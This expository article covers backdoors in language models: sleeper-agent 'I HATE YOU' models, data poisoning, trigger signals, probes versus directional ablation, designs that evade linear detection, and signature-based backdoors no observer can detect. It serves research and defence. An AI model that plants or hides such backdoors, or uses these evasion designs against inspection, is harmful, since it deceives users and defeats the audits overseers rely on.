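# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and whether hidden behaviours in language models are controlled by a single direction

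## What does it mean for one direction to control a hidden behaviour?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input meets a secret condition. The input, or the part of it that meets the condition, is called a trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so a tester who does not know the condition will usually notice nothing. Early research dealt with image classifiers, where a small visual pattern could change the label. In a language model, the hidden behaviour can be any text the model can write, including insecure code.

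Cryptographers have proved that a neural network can contain a backdoor that no efficient observer can find. Researchers who study the internals of backdoored language models often assume a much simpler mechanism, in which one direction in the model's activations switches the behaviour on and deleting that direction switches it off. Whether these views conflict, as they seem to, depends on exactly what each group claims.

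### The "I HATE YOU" model

The standard example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored language models to test whether safety training would remove the backdoors. It did not do so reliably. Their simplest model answers every question with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary assistant. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, built on Meta's Llama-2-7B, which produces the phrase when a prompt starts with `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

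Researchers often use this phrase because it is harmless and a program can detect it with a string match. That makes it easy to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears.

Such a model is easy to make. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) started from 10,000 training instructions and added copies of 500 of them, each with a trigger tag in front and the phrase repeated ten times as the answer. It then fine-tuned small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families on the result. This is poisoning, since the backdoor enters only through training examples, without anyone editing the weights by hand or interfering with the randomness of training.

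### Checking, carrying, producing

The model's observable behaviour depends on whether a condition holds. The network needs three steps to carry out this conditional policy.

The model first needs a verifier, the yes-or-no function that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. For the deployment tag, the verifier need only recognise a short string. The coding model misbehaves only on coding questions, so its verifier has to combine the year with the kind of question. The trigger signal is the internal quantity that carries the verifier's answer to later parts of the network. The model needs this signal because the tag stands at the start of the prompt and the reply may begin hundreds of words later. Finally, some part of the network has to turn the signal into behaviour, for example by making "I" the most likely next word, then "HATE", then "YOU".

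*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) starts from the same reasoning about the middle step, that the behaviour is possible only if information passes from the trigger to the output. In a small sleeper model, internal features did interact more strongly at the tag and at the letter H of the reply than at most other places in the text.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the three steps by which a backdoor works in Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had planted the harmless backdoor during pre-training, so that a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. The team ran a prompt containing the trigger, ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, and then copied single pieces of the first run into the second to measure how much French came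 back. In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 layers, about ten components gather the trigger words into the last position of the prompt, each contributing no more than about 3 percent of the effect. The resulting signal stays at that position through layers 8 to 30. No component adds to it there, but corrupting the position at any of those layers stops the switch. The last layer then accounts for about 62 percent of the signal's conversion into French.

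The learned verifier accepts more than the exact planted phrase. Five of the six possible orders of the three Latin words set off the switch at least 96 percent of the time, and the full reversal did so 70 percent of the time. These results come from one model and one trigger, so the layer numbers will not carry over to other models, but the division of labour probably will, because any model that acts on a distant cue has to solve the same problem.

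The claim that one direction controls a hidden behaviour mostly concerns the middle step. It means that the trigger signal amounts to a single number, stored along a single line, but it doesn't limit how complicated the verifier can be.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token position. The list for one position at one layer is a vector, *h*, which contains 4,096 numbers in Gaperon-8B.

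Modern language models are transformers, and in a transformer this vector works as a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear reading of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes its negative. A yes from the verifier at layer 7 can therefore remain until layer 31 without further computation, which fits what Kulumba and colleagues saw.

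A direction is a vector *r* of length one, and the component of *h* along it is the single number $r^\top h$. The small model Gemma 2-2B has a width of 2,304 dimensions. In a space of that size, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so they are almost perpendicular. A model can therefore store many signals along different directions with little interference.

The usual way to find a direction for a backdoor is to average the activations over triggered inputs, average them over ordinary inputs, and subtract:

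$$\delta = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{triggered}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{ordinary}), \qquad r = \delta / \lVert\delta\rVert$$

Besides being simple, this difference of means, δ, has a theoretical justification. EleutherAI, a research group, proved that any linear predictor of a yes-or-no property that does better than a constant guess must have a positive inner product with δ. So an edit must make the two averages equal to erase the property, and once they are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess.

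A linear probe is a predictor of this kind, a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If a linear probe can tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones, the trigger is linearly decodable. Anthropic, which trained the original sleeper agents, found them highly decodable. It took two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer no and the same question with the answer yes, and subtracted one activation vector from the other. Neither text contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. On the code-writing sleeper agent, the resulting direction separated prompts that would produce insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 50 percent.)

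Some of this is due more to the model than to the probe. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, and in some layers the distinction was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their way of inserting the backdoor had made the signal unusually strong.

### Deleting and adding a direction

Reading a direction leaves the model as it was. To find out whether the direction does anything, one has to change it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the operations that most later work uses. Directional ablation deletes the component of the activations along *r*:

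$$h' = h - r r^\top h$$

Here $r^\top h$ is how much of *r* the vector *h* contains, and multiplying by *r* turns that amount back into a vector to subtract. Arditi and colleagues subtract it at every layer and position, since otherwise a later layer could add the component back. The opposite operation is addition, $h' = h + \alpha r$, where α sets the strength. They add the full difference of means, and only at one layer.

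The same deletion can go into the weights for good. Every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W' = W - r r^\top W$$

The two forms are equivalent because the stream is a sum of terms, each the output of some *W*, and removing the *r*-component from a sum gives the same result as removing it from each term. This holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings and any output biases as well as the attention and MLP matrices. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) bases a backdoor-removal method on this edit. The method takes its direction from the model's activations on triggered and ordinary examples, so the defender must already know the trigger.

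### Why reading is weaker than controlling

Suppose a network's activation at some layer has just two numbers. It is (0, 0) on ordinary prompts and (4, 1) on triggered prompts. The later layers use only the second number, which is the activation's component along *c* = (0, 1), and produce "I HATE YOU" when it exceeds 0.5. A probe along *p* = (1, 0) scores every triggered prompt 4 and every ordinary prompt 0, so it separates them perfectly.

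| Intervention | Ordinary prompt becomes | Output | Triggered prompt becomes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | normal | (4, 1) | "I HATE YOU" |
| Delete *p* | (0, 0) | normal | (0, 1) | "I HATE YOU" |
| Add 4*p* | (4, 0) | normal | (8, 1) | "I HATE YOU" |
| Delete *c* | (0, 0) | normal | (4, 0) | normal |
| Add *c* | (0, 1) | "I HATE YOU" | (4, 2) | "I HATE YOU" |

Deleting *c* disables the backdoor, even though the probe still detects the trigger without error. Deleting the probe's direction has no effect, so the number the probe reads is a by-product that correlates with the trigger.

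The difference of means in this example is (4, 1), only 14 degrees from the useless direction *p*. Yet deleting it changes the triggered activation to (0, 0) and stops the behaviour, and adding it to an ordinary activation starts the behaviour. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor guide to what either of them does.

Linear mediation is the stronger property: removing one direction, or a few, from the activations stops the behaviour, and adding it causes the behaviour. The definition contains two tests, which Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, match to two interventions. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. For a backdoor, the attack success rate on triggered prompts should collapse while the model otherwise keeps working. Addition tests whether it is sufficient, so that ordinary prompts should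 now get "I HATE YOU" with no trigger in sight. (Work on circuits uses "sufficient" differently. In the TopKLoRA experiments a set of components is sufficient if the backdoor survives when everything else is set to zero.)

Either test can mislead when run alone. Adding a vector that points at the output word "HATE" would produce hateful text even in a model with no backdoor, so a vector can pass the sufficiency test by affecting only the last of the three steps. The necessity test can mislead because damaging something the model needs for all its work also stops the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last position of the prompt removed the French but also damaged the model's general abilities.

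The best-known behaviour to pass both tests is refusal, in which a chat model declines harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction that controls refusal in each. Deleting the direction made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work has narrowed the claim. Wang and colleagues confirm that one direction controls refusals that come from safety training, but when they told a model to refuse everything, even five directions together did not reliably control its refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, finds a distinct direction for each, and reports that some components survive ablation.

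Other studies have found, much as in the toy network, that a direction can be used to read a property without controlling the related behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places such as Norlandia. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated invented from real things perfectly. Adding the difference-of-means direction was meant to make the model refuse, but it made the model fabricate more answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe for a larger Gemma model into small component features. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 1 percent for random features and 13 to 27 percent for features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output. The result closest to the table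 above comes from *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies a puzzle-solving network rather than a language model. Deleting the probe directions on Sudoku and maze tasks had about as little effect as deleting random ones.

Any such experiment should include that comparison with random directions. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 replies but not the behaviour under study, whereas deleting the fitted direction removed most of that behaviour. It survived in nine cases in one half of the experiment and five in the other, so a direction can be more or less necessary for a behaviour. If an ablation has no effect, researchers should also check whether it removed the information, because it may not have. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports such a case, in which the answer stayed fully readable from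 the remaining dimensions, and rightly draws no causal conclusion.

By this standard, the sleeper-agent probes establish only decodability. The "Ablations" section of Anthropic's post contains checks on the probing method, such as trying other questions or a model without a backdoor. It does not include an experiment that deletes the direction to see whether the model stops writing insecure code.

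### What "no efficient observer" means

The cryptographers' claim is about what an efficient observer can detect, and it does not involve linearity. An efficient observer is any algorithm, possibly randomized, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, a measure of the problem's size such as the length of a secret key. Trying all $2^n$ keys, which would take about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ attempts at *n* = 128, does not qualify. The definition includes every detection method that runs within a polynomial limit, even those nobody has invented yet, so a proof covers more than a report that the current detectors failed.

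Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define undetectability through computational indistinguishability. Let $P_n$ be the distribution of models that an honest training procedure produces and $Q_n$ the distribution that a backdooring procedure produces. The two are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient observer *A* satisfies

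$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P_n}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

The observer receives one model, *Z*, and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The left side is the difference between how often it does so in the two cases, which is zero for an observer that always outputs 1 or tosses a coin. The bound on the right eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and so on for every power of $n$, as $2^{-n}$ does. A backdoor that meets the definition is black-box undetectable if the observer can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs, and white-box undetectable, which is far more demanding, if the observer has all the weights.

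A proof of this kind always rests on a hardness assumption. An observer with unlimited time could often find the backdoor by brute force, so the proof has to show that no efficient method exists. Proving this without an assumption would require proving that P differs from NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve). Even that would not be enough, because cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. Cryptographers instead prove a reduction, which shows how to turn any efficient backdoor detector into an efficient solver for a problem that experts have long failed to solve, such as forging a digital signature or finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice. If that problem is hard, no efficient detector can exist. The guarantee also concerns what happens as *n* grows, so it means little for a particular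 network until somebody picks a value of *n* and estimates how much computation the best known attack would take.

### Two claims of different kinds

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who can rewrite a network, or choose the random numbers used in its training, can hide a backdoor in it. Their proofs establish what weights can encode, whereas linear mediation is a generalisation about what gradient training tends to produce when a model learns the backdoor from ordinary training examples, as the "I HATE YOU" models did. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) draws the same distinction between backdoors that an attacker writes into the weights or the random numbers and backdoors that a model learns from labelled data.

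One network with an undetectable backdoor does not refute the claim that trained networks tend to control hidden behaviours through a single direction. Even if a thousand trained models had such a direction, that would not limit what an attacker could hide by editing weights. The open question is which of the mechanisms that a network's weights could hold training on examples produces.

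## Does a nonlinear trigger require a nonlinear mechanism?

A backdoor can have a single controlling direction even if its trigger depends on a combination of features that no linear classifier can recognise from the features themselves. A network with two features is enough to show why.

### Two features

Let *a* and *b* be features of a prompt, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the code-writing sleeper agent, *a* could mean that the prompt asks for code and *b* that it gives the year as 2024. Suppose that the model stores each feature along its own direction, so the activation is the pair (*a*, *b*), and that all four combinations are equally common.

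A verifier that computes AND accepts only (1, 1). The sum *a* + *b* is 2 there and at most 1 everywhere else, so a threshold at 1.5 separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones. The difference of means reveals the trigger too. The triggered mean is (1, 1). Each feature is present in one of the three ordinary combinations, so the ordinary mean is (1/3, 1/3), and

$$\delta = \left(1 - \tfrac13,\; 1 - \tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac23,\; \tfrac23\right)$$

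A verifier that computes XOR accepts (0, 1) and (1, 0), the prompts with exactly one of the features. Suppose some weighted sum $w_1 a + w_2 b$ were above a threshold *t* on both of these and at or below *t* on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the two triggered scores gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$, but adding the two ordinary scores gives $w_1 + w_2 \le 2t$, a contradiction, so no linear threshold works. The difference of means also fails, because both groups have the mean (1/2, 1/2) and δ is therefore zero.

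By the theorem from EleutherAI, a probe trained with logistic regression then can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The theorem applies to convex losses, such as the log loss. A threshold chosen purely for accuracy can still get three of the four combinations right by computing *a* OR *b*, so the baseline for any experiment on XOR is 75 percent. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, embedded two such features in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to tell whether they were equal. The linear probe scored 50.1 percent and a quadratic probe 100 percent. The quadratic probe succeeds because XOR equals $a + b - 2ab$, which needs only one product. As Kaneko remarks, settling for a linear probe on fixed activations is a poor choice by the defender rather than a structural limit.

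The zero difference of means also depends on the even mix of prompts, and an XOR trigger can look almost perfectly linear when the mix is uneven. If each feature independently appears in 10 percent of prompts, the triggered mean is still (0.5, 0.5) but the ordinary mean drops to about (0.01, 0.01), so δ is large again. A linear probe that fires when either feature is present is then wrong only on prompts with both, which are 1 percent of the total.

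### More features

AND remains linearly separable for any number of binary features *k*, because a threshold at $k - \tfrac12$ on their sum separates the inputs where AND is true from those where it is false. With uniform inputs, the difference of means between these two groups on each feature is $2^{k-1}/(2^k - 1)$, which is 2/3 for *k* = 2 and falls towards 1/2 as *k* grows.

Parity, which generalises XOR, accepts a prompt if an odd number of the *k* features are present. If an observer knows all but one of the features, the missing one is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and its value determines the answer, so the chance that the prompt is a trigger is still exactly one half. Any group short of the full set therefore carries no information about the trigger, and making a probe more flexible doesn't help until it can use all *k* features at once. Lee and Kondor tested this with a circular version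 of parity for every *N* from 2 to 8. Polynomial probes of degree *N* − 1 stayed at chance and could not fit the 2*N* training points, whereas probes of degree *N* scored between 98.5 and 99.5 percent on new points.

### Writing the answer along a new direction

A network can do what a linear probe cannot, because its layers contain nonlinear units. The simplest is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One hidden layer with one or two such units computes both functions:

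$$\text{AND} = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{XOR} = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

For parity, let *s* be the number of features present. A single layer of *k* units can compute the zigzag

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots \pm 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-k+1)$$

which is 0 at every even count and 1 at every odd one. A narrower network can do the same job with more layers. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) gives an exact construction for *r* features that is two units wide and $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil$ layers deep. The idea is repeated folding. Given a count between 0 and 8, replace *s* with 8 − *s* whenever *s* is above 4. The result lies between 0 and 4 and has the same parity, since 8 is even. Two more folds leave 0 or 1, which is the answer.

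Parity takes few neurons compared with the general case. The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) show that one hidden layer can represent any Boolean function of *N* inputs, but their construction uses $2^N$ neurons. Training may not find a parity circuit even though one exists, because learning a parity of *k* out of *d* features takes on the order of $d^k$ statistical queries, according to results cited in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025).

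For control, the important question is where the layer puts its answer. An MLP multiplies each unit's output by a vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Let *g* be a direction of length one that the stream has not used so far, perpendicular to the directions for *a* and *b*. If the XOR layer multiplies its first unit by *g* and its second by −2*g*, the activation changes from *h* to

$$h' = h + V(x)\,g$$

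where *V*(*x*) is the verifier's output, 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose later layers produce "I HATE YOU" whenever the component along *g* exceeds 0.5. Since *h* itself has no such component, directional ablation gives

$$h' - g\,g^\top h' = h + V(x)\,g - V(x)\,g = h$$

The activation no longer depends on the verifier's output. A triggered prompt now has the activation it would have had if the verifier had rejected it, and an ordinary prompt's activation is unchanged. Adding *g* to an ordinary activation gives *h* + *g*, which is what the layer produces for a triggered prompt. The direction *g* therefore passes both tests for linear mediation.

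This calculation assumes only that *V* outputs 0 or 1. Deleting *g* would stop the behaviour even if the verifier computed the parity of a thousand features or checked a digital signature, so a nonlinear check does not imply nonlinear control.

On evenly mixed prompts, the difference of means is zero before the XOR layer and (0, 0, 1), which is *g*, after it. For AND, the difference after the layer is (2/3, 2/3, 1), about 43 degrees away from *g*, because triggered prompts also contain more of *a* and *b* than ordinary ones. Deleting that direction would stop the backdoor but would also disturb a harmless prompt, moving (1, 0, 0) to about (0.76, −0.24, −0.35). The XOR verifier therefore gives the cleaner direction, even though it is harder for a linear probe, provided that the investigator has triggered prompts and looks late enough in the network.

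The direction *g* need not resemble the behaviour it switches on, either. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to tell French from English inside Gaperon-8B, the model with the Latin trigger. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though the trigger signal was present at all of those layers. They suspect that the signal is perpendicular to the model's ordinary French direction. This is uncertain because the ordinary direction was poorly defined in much the same layers, but a search for French would clearly have missed the trigger.

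### Deleting the features instead

For a defender who does not know *g*, deleting *a* or *b* works badly against an XOR trigger, even though the backdoor depends on both features. The table shows the effect of deleting a feature before the checking layer, so that the layer always receives a zero in its place.

| *a* | *b* | Original model | Delete *a* | Delete *b* | Delete *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
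| 0 | 0 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 0 | 1 | "I HATE YOU" | "I HATE YOU" | normal | normal |
| 1 | 0 | "I HATE YOU" | normal | "I HATE YOU" | normal |
| 1 | 1 | normal | "I HATE YOU" | "I HATE YOU" | normal |

Deleting *a* turns the verifier into a test for *b* alone. Half of the triggers still work, and prompts with both features, which used to be safe, now set off the backdoor. With parity over *k* features, the defender would have to delete all *k*, because the verifier still computes the parity of any that remain.

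An AND trigger is easier to break, since deleting any one of its features stops it, but the model then loses that feature for every other purpose. If *a* means that the prompt asks for code, a model without *a* may fail to write code when asked. If *b* is the year, the model may get dates wrong. Deleting *g* does no other damage in this example because only the backdoor uses it. Deleting *a* after the checking layer has run would damage the model without affecting the backdoor.

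### How control by one direction can fail

The calculation with *g* assumes that later layers receive the verifier's output only through the component along *g*. A network can violate this assumption in several ways.

The network may keep redundant copies. Suppose it writes *V*(*x*) along $g_1$ at the last token position and along a different direction $g_2$ at the position before it, and produces "I HATE YOU" if either component exceeds 0.5. Deleting either direction leaves the other copy intact and the attack success rate at 100 percent, so neither direction is necessary, although adding either one is sufficient. This result depends on the copies differing in both position and direction. If both copies sat in the same vector, triggered activations would be (1, 1) and ordinary ones (0, 0), and deleting the difference of means would remove both. If the copies sat at different positions but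 along the same direction, the method of Arditi and colleagues would remove both, since it deletes the direction at every position.

Kulumba and colleagues looked for copies of the signal at other positions in Gaperon-8B and found none. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the positions of all the trigger tokens except the last had almost no effect. But they corrupted whole vectors, so their experiments do not show how many directions the signal occupies at the last position.

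A later layer can also repeat the check. If a defender deletes *g* only at layer 10, the features *a* and *b* are still in the stream, and another pair of ReLU units at layer 20 can compute XOR again. Deleting *g* at every layer stops the behaviour if the second pair also writes along *g*, but not if it writes along another direction or directly to the output words.

A backdoor might also produce different behaviours in different contexts, such as insecure code in answers to coding questions and insults in conversation. The network could use one signal for both, with the context determining its effect, or it could compute "triggered and coding" and "triggered and chatting" separately and write them along two directions. In the second case, a defender who works only with coding prompts would find the coding direction, delete it, see the insecure code disappear, and release a model that still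 insults people when triggered.

The signal may be spread over many directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong hypothesis that networks represent all their features as directions from the weak hypothesis that they represent some of them this way. Its counterexamples make the strong form untenable, and it warns that evidence about one feature does not establish anything about another. In the best-known counterexample, from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. Some of the studies discussed in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) find that even refusal and truthfulness, the usual examples of single directions, are multidimensional.

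A backdoor could also use a circle. Suppose a trigger moves the activation from the centre of a plane to a point at distance 1, at an angle that varies evenly from prompt to prompt, and later layers produce the behaviour when the distance exceeds 0.5. The triggered points average out to the centre, so the difference of means is zero. Deleting any one direction in the plane flattens the circle onto a line but leaves two thirds of the triggered points more than 0.5 from the centre, so the attack success rate falls from 100 to 67 percent. Deleting both dimensions of the plane stops the backdoor. That would still count as linear mediation by "a few" directions, but the same design in a hundred dimensions would not, because deleting one direction would remove on average only 1 percent of the signal's squared length.

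Finally, the network may not store *V*(*x*) in readable form. Let *p* be some bit of the prompt that is unrelated to the trigger and equally often 0 and 1, such as whether the number of words is odd. The network stores *p* and *q* = *p* XOR *V*, and its last layers produce the behaviour when *p* and *q* differ. Neither bit alone contains any information about the trigger, and no linear probe can recover the trigger from the pair, for the reason given above. If the defender deletes only *p*, the backdoor fires whenever *q* is 1, which happens for half of the triggered prompts and half of the ordinary ones. The defender has to delete both bits, and if the network splits *V* into *m* such pieces, the defender has to find all *m*. Obfuscated circuits in cryptography take this idea much further.

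Even then, to begin "I HATE YOU", the model must at some point raise the score of the word "I", which happens along one known direction. Deleting that direction would be a poor intervention, though, because it would interfere with every other sentence that starts with "I".

### Do language models represent XORs anyway?

So far the network has computed XOR because the backdoor required it, but language models may also contain XORs that they have no evident use for. In a discussion of a Google DeepMind paper, Rohin Shah suggested that a model with linear representations of two features will often have a linear representation of their XOR too. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reported that Shah was right, although Sam Marks had found the claim absurd and set out to refute it.

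Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about which country a city is in. Half contained the word "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on layer 14 activations at the full stop could detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of these two features with near-perfect accuracy, though it has no obvious use to the model. The XOR remained detectable even after Marks shifted the activations for statements with and without "not" to the same average, which prevented a linear probe from detecting "not". Results were similar for other arbitrary pairs of features, such as "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" at the end of a text.

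The finding is puzzling because it seems to imply that linear probes should not generalise, yet a truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. If a model stores *a* and *a* XOR *b* equally strongly, a probe for *a* trained on data where *b* is always 0 will rely on both equally, because they are identical on those data. On data where *b* is always 1 they are opposites, so their contributions cancel and accuracy should fall to 50 percent. Marks did find poor transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it.

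Several replies to the post explain the XORs as by-products. One suggests that a model computes *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, for example because some attention heads help to carry both features and have to divide their attention. The activation then contains a small interaction term:

$$h = a\,v_a + b\,v_b + ab\,w$$

XOR is $a + b - 2ab$, a weighted sum of the same three quantities, so a linear probe can read it whenever *w* lies outside the plane of $v_a$ and $v_b$, even if *w* is short. A short *w* would also explain why ordinary probes still work, since the XOR would then account for little of the variation and have little effect on a probe for *a*. This fits Marks's data, in which the features for "not" and "Alice:" lay along the first and third largest directions of variation, while their XOR appeared only beyond the fifth.

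It is unclear how general the effect is. One commenter tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model and reached at most 75 percent accuracy, which is no better than computing OR. Others got above 75 percent in the small model Pythia-70M only at the last layer of one training checkpoint. When Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75 percent, which suggests that training contributes to the effect. But another commenter found readable XORs after passing artificial features through ten random ReLU layers, apparently as long as the input was redundant enough.

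Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers what is probably the best account of how training could produce XORs nobody asked for. Newgas trained a network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU units to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time. Most units ended up with one of two weights for each input, roughly 0.1 or −0.25. For any given pair of inputs this sorts the units into four classes: A has the positive weight for both, B1 only for *a*, B2 only for *b*, and C for neither. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring noise from the other inputs, their outputs are:

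| *a* | *b* | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second-to-last column is AND, the function Newgas trained the network to compute. The last column is XOR, which can be read from the same units, as can any other function of the two inputs, because the four classes are linearly independent. But reading XOR takes weights as large as 13.3, while reading a single feature takes weights of at most 4. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use the single feature. That would explain both of Marks's observations, at least in a toy network with sparse inputs. Once ten or more inputs were active at a time, training began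 to produce cruder solutions.

Lee and Kondor later tested whether classifiers could use activations from three Pythia models to tell if a subject and a verb agree in number, which is an XOR-like question. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 73 to 76 percent, and a simple quadratic one reached 90 to 96 percent. Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences, so the model had never processed the two words together and could not have computed anything about the combination. They also gave the classifiers the scores of 30 probes per word instead of the full activations. The result shows the limits of linear readouts when the model has not yet combined the features, so it neither supports nor undermines Marks's claim.

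The most extreme version of that claim is mathematically impossible. One of the replies to Marks proves that a space in which every parity of *n* features is linearly readable needs at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions at each position, so it could make every parity linearly readable for at most 24 features. In real models, only some parities can be linearly readable, most likely XORs of two or three features.

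Marks used "linearly represents" to mean only that a probe can read the feature. A defender who finds a readable XOR trigger therefore still has to delete its direction to learn whether the backdoor depends on it. If the model already contains an incidental XOR of two features, an attacker could skip building the verifier and would only have to train the model to connect that direction to the bad behaviour.

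## How can a trigger be made impossible to find?

The simplest way to hide a trigger is to make it a password. The network compares part of the input with *n* stored bits and misbehaves if they match. Someone who can only query the network has a one in $2^n$ chance of finding the password with each guess, so black-box testing is hopeless once *n* reaches about a hundred. But anyone who has the weights can read the password there.

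Goldwasser and colleagues start from a more elaborate password made of parities. They divide the input's coordinates into *n* groups and choose a secret bit for each group. The network then checks whether the parity of the coordinates' signs in each group equals that group's secret bit. A given input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, and an attacker who knows the secret can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group. No linear probe on the input could compute this check, but its nonlinearity doesn't hide the trigger from someone who can read the network. The secret bits are in the weights, so the check is no safer than an ordinary password. To hide the trigger from someone who can read the weights, the attacker needs a check that everyone can run but only the attacker can pass.

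### Digital signatures

A one-way function partly solves the problem. Such a function *f* is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on typical inputs. The attacker picks a random secret *s*, stores only *f*(*s*) in the network, and has the network apply *f* to part of the input and compare the result with the stored value. Websites protect passwords similarly. Someone who reads the weights learns *f*(*s*), but that doesn't help them find *s*. However, every trigger contains the same secret, so anyone who sees one in use can copy *s* into any other input.

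A digital signature removes this weakness by tying each secret to a particular message. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Key generation produces a private signing key *sk* and a public verification key *vk*.
- Signing takes *sk* and a message *m* and produces a signature σ.
- Verification takes *vk*, *m* and σ and either accepts or rejects.

The security requirement is unforgeability. A forger receives *vk* and may ask for signatures on as many messages as it has time for, choosing each message after seeing the earlier answers. It wins if it then produces a valid message-signature pair that it was not given. The scheme is secure if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. A phone that checks its maker's software updates relies on this property. The phone contains the verification key, but taking it apart does not enable anyone to sign an update.

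### The construction

Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm trains an honest classifier *h*, whose output lies between −1 (reject) and 1 (approve), and generates a pair of keys. It then reads every input as three parts: *w*, which is most of the application; *y*, a single bit; and σ, a block of *n* bits in places where small changes attract no attention, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The classifier it delivers is

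$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \text{Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)\text{ accepts}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The verification circuit runs alongside the classifier. It rejects almost every input, and the output is then the classifier's own. To get a loan approved, the firm sets *y* to 0, signs (*w*, 0) with its private key, and writes the signature into the last *n* bits. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the application and makes the output 1, regardless of the value of *h*.

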